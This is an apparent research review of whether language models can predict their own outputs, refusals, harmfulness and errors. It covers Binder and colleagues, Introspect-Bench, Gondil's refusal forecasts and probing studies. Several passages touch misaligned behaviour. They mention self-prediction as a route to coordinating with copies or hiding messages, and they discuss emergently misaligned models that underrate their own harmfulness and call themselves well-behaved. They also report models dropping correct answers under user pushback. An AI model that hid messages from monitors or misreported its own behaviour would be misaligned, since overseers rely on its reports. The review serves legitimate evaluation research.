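Binder and colleagues left several properties out of their main evaluation because most models couldn't predict them better than the most common answer would. The average of 49.4% therefore covers properties that the researchers chose partly because models could learn them. Among those they left out were:

- the name of the main character in a story of about 500 words,
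- the length of a response, in three ranges from "1 to 10" words to "more than 20",
- whether a review of a film would be positive or negative.

Binder and colleagues think models fail at these tasks because they would have to work through a long response in a single forward pass. This fits the sharp drop in accuracy after the first word. One of the length questions is weak evidence, though, because it concerned a short paragraph about photosynthesis, and nearly every such paragraph has more than 20 words. A model can hardly beat a guess that is almost always right. The character's name is a better example, since the answer varies and the model has to write some of the story before it reaches the name.

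The preprint also describes a property that Llama 70B learned to predict, but no better than GPT-4o did. When a user replies "Are you sure?" to a model's answer, some models abandon the answer. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to say in advance whether it would do so. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. The pattern must therefore be learnable from Llama's behaviour alone, perhaps because Llama gives in more often on certain kinds of question. Without GPT-4o's score for comparison, Llama's 74.5% could have been mistaken for evidence of an advantage in predicting itself, since it is far better than any score for spelling. The conference version leaves this comparison out.

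Practice at predicting letters and words didn't prepare models for broader questions about their answers. After the main self-prediction training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" only about 54% of the time. It did no better at predicting whether its answer to a factual question would be correct.

Binder and colleagues looked for wider effects using the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. They compared the self-trained GPT-4o with a version trained on similar tasks that didn't require it to predict itself. On the Predict Tokens test, the self-trained model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41, while the comparison model stayed at 0.26. Binder and colleagues note that this task is very close to what the self-trained model had trained on. Over the whole collection, the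 self-trained model scored 0.48 and the comparison model 0.49.

The researchers also checked for abilities that could be dangerous. A model that can predict itself might be able to coordinate with a copy of itself without communicating, or write text with hidden messages that only it can read. The training did not meaningfully improve either ability. Self-prediction was a narrow skill for the models of 2024, and it had little practical use because, as the researchers note, the easiest way to find out how a model would respond to a short prompt is to run it.

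### A citation that doesn't lead anywhere

Later work sometimes describes the spelling result as more general than it was. Naphade and colleagues write that language models can "latently predict the orthography of their next output token" and credit this to the 2024 paper by Kadavath and others, listed as *Language models can learn to inspect their own activations*. The paper's identifier is only a placeholder, and a search for the title finds no such paper.

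Binder and colleagues' paper, which fits the description, has its own entry in the same reference list. Naphade and colleagues cite the untraceable paper for three other claims, all of which also match Binder and colleagues' work: that self-prediction is a trainable skill that generalises, that comparing a model with outside models can reveal introspection, and that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. The mix-up may come from a real 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It tested whether models know which questions they can answer and included a similar comparison between a model and an outside observer.

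Binder and colleagues found that models could often give one early letter of their answer after training on 30,000 examples, but did poorly without that training. The phrase "latently predict the orthography" overstates this result, because it suggests that models can routinely spell their next token.

### Do newer models learn it too?

They do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, gave four newer models the same kind of training, with 30,000 questions about properties of their own responses, such as the second word or whether the chosen option would be among the first few. They tested the models on categories of prompts that they had kept out of the training:

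| Model | Before training | After training | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

After training, every model scored at least 26 points higher than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. The scores are much higher than those from 2024, but the mix of questions and prompts was different, so they don't show that models have become better at spelling words they haven't written. The table compares each model only with its untrained version and the most common answer, so it confirms that the skill can be trained but doesn't show whether each model predicts itself better than an outside model would.

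Blandfort and Pawar mainly wanted to know whether such training gives a model broader knowledge of its own behaviour. They asked the models how often they would do certain things, such as dropping a correct answer when a user disagrees, and compared the replies with how often the models actually did them. They measured the match with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. After the training, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen3 30B. It stayed close to zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B.

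On one test of discrimination in decisions about people, Llama's descriptions of itself did become more accurate. But its behaviour had also become more like that of other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. After Blandfort and Pawar subtracted that effect, almost none of the improvement remained. A model can thus become good at predicting its response to one prompt and still have almost no knowledge of how it tends to behave.

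*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also made a comparison with outside models, but it trained models to describe what happens inside a network, for example what an internal feature represents or how removing part of the input would affect the result. Models learned to explain themselves more accurately than other models could explain them, even when the other model was more capable. The advantage that Binder and colleagues found for letters and words is therefore not limited to questions about output, although here too models needed fine-tuning to show it.

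*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the question of whether introspection can emerge in models that no one has trained to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's results give a mixed first answer. Before any such training, Qwen3 30B did worse than always guessing the most common answer, and Llama 3.3 70B barely beat that baseline, but Gemma 4 31B beat it by 14 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 24.

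## Can models do it without special training?

Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that, on questions about their own outputs, models without special training barely matched the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The models also refused about half of the questions. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, clearly beat that baseline, but their scores are averages over many properties. Introspect-Bench, a benchmark by Naphade and colleagues, is more specific: models must give a single word of an answer they haven't written yet. Without training for this task, the best model was right 60.4% of the time.

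### Predicting the K-th word

The task uses 200 open-ended creative-writing questions from Dolly 15k, a public collection of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. The researchers show the model a question and ask for, for example, the second word it will output "when answering this question normally". The model must reply immediately with one word, which must exactly match the word at that position in its recorded answer.

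Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B, a model from Nous Research, to 60.4% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between these two models is unlikely to be luck. Hermes is almost six times the size of Llama, so larger models aren't necessarily better at the task.

### Which words did the models have to predict?

The paper gives the range of K as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, and the first word hardly tests foresight at all. Suppose a model got every first word right and all positions count equally. Its overall score then tells us the lowest accuracy it can have had on the remaining words:

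| Model | Overall score | Later words, if K runs from 1 to 3 | Later words, if K runs from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | at least 40.6% | at least 56.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | at least 7.3% | at least 31.3% |

Hermes may have failed almost completely after the first word if there were three positions, but it must have predicted nearly a third of the later words if there were ten. The paper's listing on the ICLR website repeats the abstract and doesn't show which range is right. But Naphade and colleagues have released the benchmark's code, so other researchers could rerun the task and report each position separately.

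Llama 3.3 70B must have predicted at least 40% of its later words in either case, which is surprisingly high. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, the older Llama 3.1 70B got only about one in eight of its second words right, and even fewer of its third words, even after training. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size and had no such training, so its higher score is probably due to easier words in Introspect-Bench rather than a much better ability to predict its own words.

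### How many of the words could anyone guess?

Chat models often begin a piece of creative writing with a stock phrase. If a model opened 45% of its answers with "Once upon a time", it could score 45% on the second word by always predicting "upon", whatever the question. Naphade and colleagues don't report how well this strategy would do. A fair baseline would predict each model's most common word at each position. If that baseline scored 30%, Llama's 60.4% would be good evidence that it uses the question to predict what it will write, but a baseline of 58% would account for nearly all of Llama's score.

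A result for the same model shows how much an outside comparison can matter. Blandfort and Pawar had Llama 3.3 70B predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in different subjects. Even when it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its actual behaviour at only 0.20. The average behaviour of other models, which can be calculated without consulting Llama, correlated at 0.37. This test concerned rates of behaviour, so a comparison for predicting words might give a different result.

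The results table also has a row labelled "Self Introspection", which the paper doesn't explain. If this row is an average of the models' scores at predicting themselves, it adds nothing to the individual scores. If it comes from a separate measurement, readers can't tell what the models had to do. The row shouldn't count as evidence until someone explains it.

Models without special training do poorly on several other tests where a plausible guess isn't enough. In the word-association test by Ezra and colleagues, models recognised most of the words that would be on their lists, but also picked many that wouldn't. This is what we would expect if they only judged whether a word was related to the target. To predict the list, a model also has to know which five of the many related words it would choose.

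In one task from the Situational Awareness Dataset, models predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, every model did only slightly better than chance. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* also reported a negative result on a simple choice between two possible next words.

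### Do models predict themselves better than other models do?

Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better overall than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

But this figure pools four different tasks, and word prediction is only one of them. In other parts of the benchmark, a model has to:

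- pick which of three paraphrased prompts led it to write a given text,
- guess a word from ten clues that it wrote earlier,
- write a prompt that would make it reproduce an earlier response.

A model that picks the right prompt is judging text that already exists. A model may find its own clues easier because it makes the same associations when writing and reading them, which doesn't require foresight. The instructions for reconstructing a prompt include thinking first, so that task doesn't exclude written reasoning.

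The pooled result could therefore be significant even if models had no advantage at predicting words. Naphade and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't transfer easily from one task to another, so an average over four tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. To support their claim about words, they would need to report the comparison for the word task alone, preferably excluding the first word.

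The advantage may also be limited to a few models. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used tests that don't rely on a model's descriptions of itself. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed signs of modelling themselves that other strategies couldn't explain.

### Was hidden reasoning off?

We can't tell whether some of the eleven models tested on Introspect-Bench answered without reasoning aloud. The prompt forbids step-by-step thinking, but the paper's description of the setup gives no setting for the separate reasoning mode that many models have.

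These settings differ between companies. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) lists the ones used to turn reasoning on. Anthropic's and Google's models accept a limit on reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level. Zeng and colleagues reached Grok through the OpenRouter service and sent no setting, so whether it reasoned depended on the model. Naphade and colleagues also used OpenRouter, and their models include Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ackerman gives two sets of results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently one with thinking and one without.

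Hidden reasoning can't explain the best score, because Llama 3.3 70B, which achieved it, has no reasoning mode. But it could distort the comparison between models. A model that drafts its answer in hidden reasoning can copy the second word from the draft. If it drafts another model's answer, it will probably write in its own style and get the word wrong. Each model would then predict itself better than other models could, but by copying from a draft rather than by foreseeing the word.

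### Teaching a model new opening words

Naphade and colleagues also studied how a model might learn to know its own words without being trained to predict them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to use an arbitrary first or second word in its answers to 500 questions. For example, a model might learn to begin its answer to a question about the moon with "purple". When asked, the model could then name the word, with its output limited to 50 labels.

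The arbitrary words are a strength of this experiment. Nothing about the moon suggests "purple", so an outside observer couldn't guess the word from the question, stock phrases or general knowledge of AI models. If the 50 labels were equally common, guessing would be right 2% of the time.

But the model may have learned to associate each question with a word. The request for a prediction repeats the question, which may be enough to bring up "purple" without the model working out how its answer would begin. Similarly, a person who has memorised that "moon" goes with "purple" can name the word without knowing that it is part of an answer.

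Limiting the output to the 50 labels makes the task even easier. Suppose the model assigns "purple" a probability of 0.1% and every other label a lower one. In an unrestricted test, it would almost certainly write something else and fail, but "purple" ranks first among the labels. A weak association would therefore be enough for a perfect score.

Binder and colleagues had a better safeguard in their own experiment on changed behaviour. They asked models about new prompts, so the models could not answer by recalling a word they had memorised for each question.

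Researchers could run two further checks. First, they could ask the model which label goes with the question, without mentioning its answer. If the model did just as well, an association would be enough to explain the result. Second, they could add an instruction that changes the answer, such as a request to write in French, and include the same instruction in the hypothetical question. If the model does answer in French, it should predict a French word if it forecasts its answer, but would still say "purple" if it relies on the association. This second check would need an unrestricted output, since the French word might not be among the labels.

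### Forecasting a verdict instead of a word

The result was more encouraging on the benchmark's long-horizon task, in which OpenAI's GPT 5.2 predicted, without reasoning, what it would conclude about ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its final conclusions than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just reporting its first opinion.

The dilemmas were also better chosen than the questions in the word task. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly, so knowing how AI models generally judge dilemmas is less useful.

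A general idea of what reasoning does could still be enough. Suppose GPT 5.2's immediate answers tend to be extreme, with 90% for one option, and its reasoned verdicts tend to be closer to 70%. It could improve its forecasts by moving all of them towards the middle, without foreseeing anything about a particular dilemma. To rule this out, researchers could apply the same correction to the immediate answers and see whether the forecasts still come closer. (GPT 5.2 also has a reasoning mode, so hidden reasoning is a concern here too, although it would have helped the immediate answers as well.)

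Naphade and colleagues propose a mechanism they call attention diffusion. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how strongly each earlier position in the text affects the current one. They compared attention in Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model in their fine-tuning experiment, when it was forecasting its reasoned verdict and when it was answering immediately. In layer 60, attention was more spread out during the forecasts on every dilemma. Its entropy, a measure of this spread, was higher by 0.53 on average ($p < 10^{-12}$).

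The very small p-value shows that the difference is consistent, but not that the difference helps the model predict itself. The prompt for a forecast is several sentences longer than the prompt for an immediate answer, so attention has more positions to spread over. A prompt of the same length that asks for something else would show how much of the difference comes from length alone. The analysis also covers only dilemmas, so it doesn't show how Llama 3.3 70B, or any other model, predicts a word.

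### What about newer models?

All eleven models tested on Introspect-Bench were released in 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published a comparable word test for models released in the second half of 2026, but two recent studies test newer models on related questions.

Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning, along with six smaller models. The models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways, such as breaking a policy while using a tool. When they had the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour.

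The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and the correlation was 0.28. A model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02. The three frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying which habits were their own.

These questions concern rates of behaviour rather than specific words, so they don't show that models can't foresee a word. But they suggest a useful addition to Introspect-Bench: asking the model to predict the second word a typical AI assistant would write. If it predicted the word as well this way as when asked about itself, its success would not depend on knowing anything about itself.

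Zeng and colleagues come closer to testing the output itself. They subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, from the model's score, and call the difference skill. Among 18 models, the highest average skill was 0.147, where 0 means no better than the rule. Even this figure overstates skill, because they set the rule's score to zero on two of the nine tasks. In one of these, the model has to predict its full output, so any resemblance to the real output counts as skill.

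Even a strong model can mispredict its own output. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solutions to a programming problem would use at least one of a set of built-in functions. It said 92%, explaining that `max()`, one of the functions, was the usual choice for such a problem. Only one of its five sampled solutions used any of them. Opus 4.7 had a reasonable idea of how programmers solve the problem, but it predicted its own solutions poorly.

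Zeng and colleagues let the models reason before they answered, so their results don't directly show what the models can do without reasoning. The results could overstate or understate that ability, because turning on the reasoning mode made some families of models better at the task and others worse.

One of their additional tasks is very close to predicting the next token. Given a multiple-choice question, a model must predict either which letter it would be second most likely to choose or the gap between the probabilities of its top two letters. The researchers get the correct answers from the model's output probabilities, so they can only test models with public weights. When they added this task to the other nine, average skill fell for all seven models, by 0.008 to 0.040.

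These falls look small, but each task makes up only a tenth of the new average. Skill on this task must therefore have been 0.08 to 0.40 lower than the model's average on the other nine. Since no model averaged more than 0.147 on those, none can have beaten the simple rule by more than about 0.07, and at least one did much worse than the rule. (Some of the shortfall may come from badly formatted answers, which receive the lowest possible score.)

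Llama 3.3 70B, the best model at the word task on Introspect-Bench, was one of the seven. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, a single forward pass produces the same probabilities it was asked to report. Yet it could report them at most slightly better than a rule that ignores the question.

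## Can models foresee toxicity, refusal or error in what they will write?

Naphade and colleagues use toxicity as the example property in their definition, but none of the four tasks in their benchmark tests it. No published test seems to compare a model's forecasts of its own toxicity with an outside observer's. The closest evidence comes from a small experiment on harmfulness scores and a larger study of refusals.

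### Why toxicity is harder to test than a letter

Toxicity usually depends on the whole continuation, unlike the second letter of a word, which depends only on that word. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) traces toxicity to single tokens only indirectly, by scoring a complete continuation and then checking how far the score falls when one token is missing. A model that can predict its next word may be unable to predict an insult ten words later. The models that Binder and colleagues trained also had trouble with longer outputs, and most couldn't predict whether their film review would be positive. Toxicity can also change from one sample to the next, and a judge has to decide what counts as toxic.

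The prompt may also make the answer obvious. Any reader would expect an insult after "He threw the plate at the wall and screamed, 'You useless". But "The new neighbours moved in on Saturday, and my uncle says they" might continue with "seem friendly" or with a slur. A reader can't tell how often a particular model would write each, so an accurate forecast here would be more impressive.

Older models often continued toxic prompts with toxic text. In *GLaM* (2021), the toxicity of a model's continuations closely followed that of its prompts, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that larger models matched their prompts more consistently than smaller ones. People don't necessarily write this way. Gehman and colleagues split sentences from the web in half and found a slightly negative correlation, −0.08, between the toxicity of the two halves. An observer could therefore forecast the toxicity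 of many continuations just by knowing that language models tend to match a prompt's tone. But *GLaM* also reports that even mild prompts were very likely to produce some toxic continuations, so mild prompts are a better test of whether a model can foresee its own toxicity.

### Can a model predict how harmful its answer will be?

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful example, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. This kind of training can make a model harmful on unrelated topics too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Before answering each of 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, the models predicted how harmful a judge would find their answers. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rated answers from 1 (harmless) to 5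 (highly harmful).

All the models overestimated the scores of harmless answers and underestimated the scores of harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the models have limited ability to predict harmfulness, but add that the pattern could be regression to the mean. If a model is equally likely to write an answer that scores 1 and one that scores 5, the best forecast is 3, which is two points too high in one case and two points too low in the other. A model that always predicts 3, whatever the question, would make the same errors. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether a model can estimate its own odds of writing a harmful answer. Comparing each forecast with the average score of many answers to the same question would be more informative.

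The models were only modestly more accurate when they rated their answers after seeing them. Much of the error must therefore come from disagreeing with the judge about what is harmful, not from failing to foresee the answer.

Models may do better when they describe their general character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1 models, some with harmful training and some with corrective training after it. Versions that rated themselves as more harmful tended to be more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But this result compares whole models, and a model could describe its character accurately without being able to predict which of its answers will be harmful.

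Even models' general descriptions of themselves can be badly wrong. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, and these models always said they resembled a well-behaved AI system. But when each model answered every question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

Blandfort and Pawar found a more general bias. Models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about "capable AI agents in general". The gap was 15 percentage points when the models had only a description of the situation and 9 points when they saw the exact test questions. A model could therefore rank prompts correctly by risk and still underestimate the risk of each one.

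### Predicting refusals

Models do much better at predicting refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on 300 requests. The requests covered ten topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud and hate speech, at five levels of harm from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request had three wordings, so most of the models received 900 prompts.

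In one conversation, the model was given a request and predicted whether it would refuse. It also rated its confidence and how harmful the request was, both from 1 to 5. In a new conversation, it responded to the same request. A classifier then sorted the response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted the two kinds of refusal together.

Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because a model may be good at telling requests apart but too quick to predict a refusal. Gondil therefore used signal detection theory, which measures the two things separately. The hit rate $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of answered requests that it wrongly expected to refuse. Sensitivity, $d'$, and bias, $c$, are

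$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the requests better. A negative $c$ means it predicts refusal too readily, and a positive $c$ means it does so too rarely.

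Here are three imaginary models with the same sensitivity, each of which refuses a quarter of all requests:

| Imaginary model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Predicts refusal too often | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 62% |
| Predicts refusal too rarely | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 86% |

The models are equally good at separating the requests they will refuse from those they will answer, but their accuracy differs by up to 24 points. The last model fails to predict half of its refusals but is still the most accurate, because it answers most requests.

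These are the results for the real models. Gondil reports $d'$, $c$ and accuracy, and the hit and false-alarm rates follow from the first two:

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.5% | 9.1% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 2.5% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.6% | 8.4% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |
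| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.4% | 21.6% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Gondil describes Sonnet 4.5 as an improvement on Sonnet 4. It is more accurate because it raises fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity is slightly lower. Sonnet 4 might be preferable as a warning system, since it missed only three of its own refusals.

Llama's figures are inconsistent. They imply a false-alarm rate of about 22% on the requests it answered, but Gondil also reports that it mispredicted its response to 31% of the requests it almost always answered. A false-alarm rate of 31% would lower its $d'$ to about 3.0.

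### Where the refusal forecasts fail

Accuracy was lowest on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others:

| Share of wordings refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

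The middle rows contain requests that a model refused in one or two of their three wordings. Always predicting each request's more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well, while the two Claude models did 8 to 12 points better. Each Claude model had only 32 to 38 such requests, so this is modest evidence that they could tell which wordings they would refuse.

Gondil also concludes that ambiguous requests are rare, because almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But a rate calculated from three wordings can't fall in that range. Sampling each wording many times would show whether such requests exist.

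The reported fall in sensitivity near the boundary has a similar problem. For GPT-5.2, Gondil reports a $d'$ of 1.78 on the requests it consistently answered and 0.51 on those it refused about a third of the time. But the first group contains no refusals, so it has no real hit rate, and Gondil's correction for extreme values sets it to 50%. Combined with GPT-5.2's few false alarms, this gives a $d'$ of about 1.8, almost exactly the reported figure. Accuracy does fall near the boundary, but these numbers don't show how much sensitivity falls.

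Accuracy by topic differs between models. The Claude models correctly predicted 98.9% to 100% of their responses to hate-speech requests, while GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 82.2%, its lowest accuracy on any topic.

Confidence ratings are useful for only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. At that rating, GPT-5.2 was right 89.8% of the time, barely above its average, and Llama was right 76.3% of the time, below its average.

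The definition of refusal also matters a lot. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. The models may have correctly predicted that they would decline something, but not how much.

### Could anyone have predicted the refusals?

Gondil didn't ask any model to predict another model's refusals, so the study can't show that models predict their own refusals better than other models would. An outside observer might do very well, because the harm level of a request is a strong predictor of how a model will respond.

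Gondil reports that Sonnet 4 refused 0.3% of prompts at level 3, "borderline", and 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". These rates fit its total number of refusals if it answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5. An observer who saw only the level, and predicted an answer for levels 1 to 3 and a refusal for levels 4 and 5, would be wrong about the 43% of level-4 prompts that Sonnet 4 answered and almost nothing else. Level 4 makes up a sixth of the prompts, so the observer would be right about 93% of the time, roughly the same as Sonnet 4's own 93.0%.

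Sonnet 4 beat this rule on the level-4 prompts, where it made errors on 20.7% and the rule made errors on 43%. It lost that advantage at level 3 by predicting refusals that didn't happen. Its level-4 forecasts must have used something besides the harm level, but that could be the topic or the wording, which another model can also read.

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, earlier trained a separate classifier to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse a question, using only the question. It was right 76% of the time. This is less accurate than Gondil's results, but the comparison isn't fair because the model and questions were different and many of the training labels came from another classifier.

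When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' estimates about themselves (0.35) than with its own estimates (0.24). Those estimates were of rates over many situations, so the result could differ for single refusals. But the same comparison would be easy to add to Gondil's study by asking Sonnet 4.5 whether it would refuse and checking how well its answer predicts whether GPT-5.2 refuses.

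Zeng and colleagues give an example in which a sensible reading of the prompt leads to the wrong prediction. Claude Opus 4.7 answered a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse, then had to say which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse. As most readers would, it chose the instruction to assume the worst and refuse if any misuse was possible. It never refused in five samples with that instruction. The only refusal came in one of five samples with an instruction to reply in JSON, a data format. Opus 4.7 could reason in writing before predicting, so a ban on written reasoning didn't cause this failure.

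It is also unclear whether the models Gondil tested reasoned before predicting. Gondil prompted them for only a short JSON reply, with the prediction before the confidence and harm ratings, so they couldn't use those written ratings to reach the prediction. But Gondil doesn't report whether hidden reasoning was off. Llama 3.1 405B has no reasoning mode, so hidden reasoning can't explain its $d'$, but it could have helped the other three models.

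### Reading a refusal from the first token

Refusals may be easier to foresee than toxicity because they often begin with a telltale word, such as "Sorry". In those cases, the model's ordinary next-token probabilities at the start of the response already indicate whether it will be a refusal.

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used those probabilities to detect toxic prompts. A simple version uses the probability that the response will start with "Sorry". The full method, MULI, trains a linear model on the scores of all possible first tokens. It outperformed the dedicated toxicity detectors of the time on several measures.

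In MULI, short for "Moderation Using LLM Introspection", the language model computes its usual scores for a prompt, and a separate model uses them to judge whether the prompt is toxic. Despite the name, the language model doesn't report anything about itself. The verdict also doesn't cover the response, which can differ from the prompt. If a user asks for an insult and the model is about to refuse, the prompt is toxic but the response isn't. Hu and colleagues therefore show that the scores contain information about harmful requests, but not that the model can use this information to answer a question about its own response.

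### Predicting errors

Researchers have studied forecasts of correctness for longer. According to Gondil, the 2022 paper by Kadavath and others found that models can often identify when they know a fact. But correctness depends on the world as well as on the output. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia might foresee its answer perfectly and still wrongly predict that the answer will be correct. Another model might rightly expect to fail on an obscure question without foreseeing a single word of its answer. Naphade and colleagues similarly object that such tests mix self-knowledge with knowledge of the subject.

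Zeng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by showing the model the correct answer and asking how likely its own answer is to match. In one case, a straight man tries on clothes while a gay man stands and watches, and the question is who was uninterested in fashion. The official answer is the gay man. Shown this answer, Claude Opus 4.7 noted that it might choose "Not enough information" but still estimated a 60% chance of matching. It chose "Not enough information" in all five samples, so its estimate was far too high.

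### How to test toxicity forecasts

A good test would use prompts that look equally harmless but lead a model to write toxic text at different rates. These could come from Gehman and colleagues' collection, which contains 77,272 prompts that their toxicity tool rated as non-toxic. The researcher would sample perhaps 100 continuations of each prompt, then pair prompts with similar toxicity scores but very different rates of toxic continuations. A few pairs will look different only by luck, so the researcher should use a second batch of samples to set the correct answers.

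Matching the prompts' scores isn't enough, because a reader may notice hints that an automated tool misses. Using two models makes it possible to cancel out such hints. The researcher would look for pairs on which the models behave in opposite ways, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Toxic continuations by model A | Toxic continuations by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% |

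Each model then predicts, in a fresh conversation and without reasoning, which prompt it is more likely to continue with toxic text. Anyone who judges only by the prompts will give the same answer for both models, be right about one and wrong about the other, and so score exactly 50%. If both models scored well above 50% on their own behaviour, their predictions would have to reflect some difference between the models.

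Having a model choose between two prompts also avoids asking it to report how often it writes something toxic. Blandfort and Pawar found that such comparisons tracked behaviour better than direct estimates did, with an average correlation of 0.22 rather than 0.04.

The difference between the models could still come from a habit that an outsider can learn. For example, model A might be ruder about neighbours than about colleagues. To test this, the researcher should train model B on A's continuations of other prompts, then have B predict A's continuations on the test pairs. If B predicts them as well as A does, knowing A's habits is enough to explain A's score.

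The models need to write toxic text often enough to test, and ordinary chat models may not. The unmodified GPT-4.1 models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested averaged only 0.07 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, even when scored on the worst of ten responses to each prompt. The fine-tuned models from Weckauff and colleagues would be more suitable because they follow instructions but give harmful answers in some runs and harmless ones in others. The models should also rate some finished continuations, so that the researcher can tell whether a model failed to foresee the text or disagreed with the judge about what is toxic.

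## What do a model's activations already contain about the coming text?

The first-token scores that Hu and colleagues used come from a model's last layer. The layers below compute many thousands of other numbers while the model reads a prompt, and researchers have used probes to look in them for information about text the model hasn't written yet. A probe can often predict roughly how long a response will be, whether it will be a refusal, or which answer it will end with. Models do much worse when asked to predict some of these properties themselves.

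### How researchers train a probe

To build a probe for response length, a researcher gives the model a few thousand prompts and saves its activations at the last token of each one, just before the response starts. The model then writes its responses, and the researcher counts the tokens in each. Using most of this data, the researcher trains the probe to predict the length from the activations, without changing the language model, and then tests the probe on the rest.

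The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. More flexible probes can pick up more complicated patterns, but they can also score well by memorising labels, as Ma and Rui note in *Where's the Plan?* (2026).

If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. As with self-prediction, the information may be obvious from the prompt ("Write a haiku" and "Write an essay" call for very different lengths), so the probe has to outperform a classifier given only the prompts.

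A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Even a model that uses the information when it writes may be unable to state it when asked.

### Length, animals and final answers

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes for six properties. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B, along with the base version of each, which has had only pretraining. The probes predicted:

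- the length of an ordinary response in tokens,
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem,
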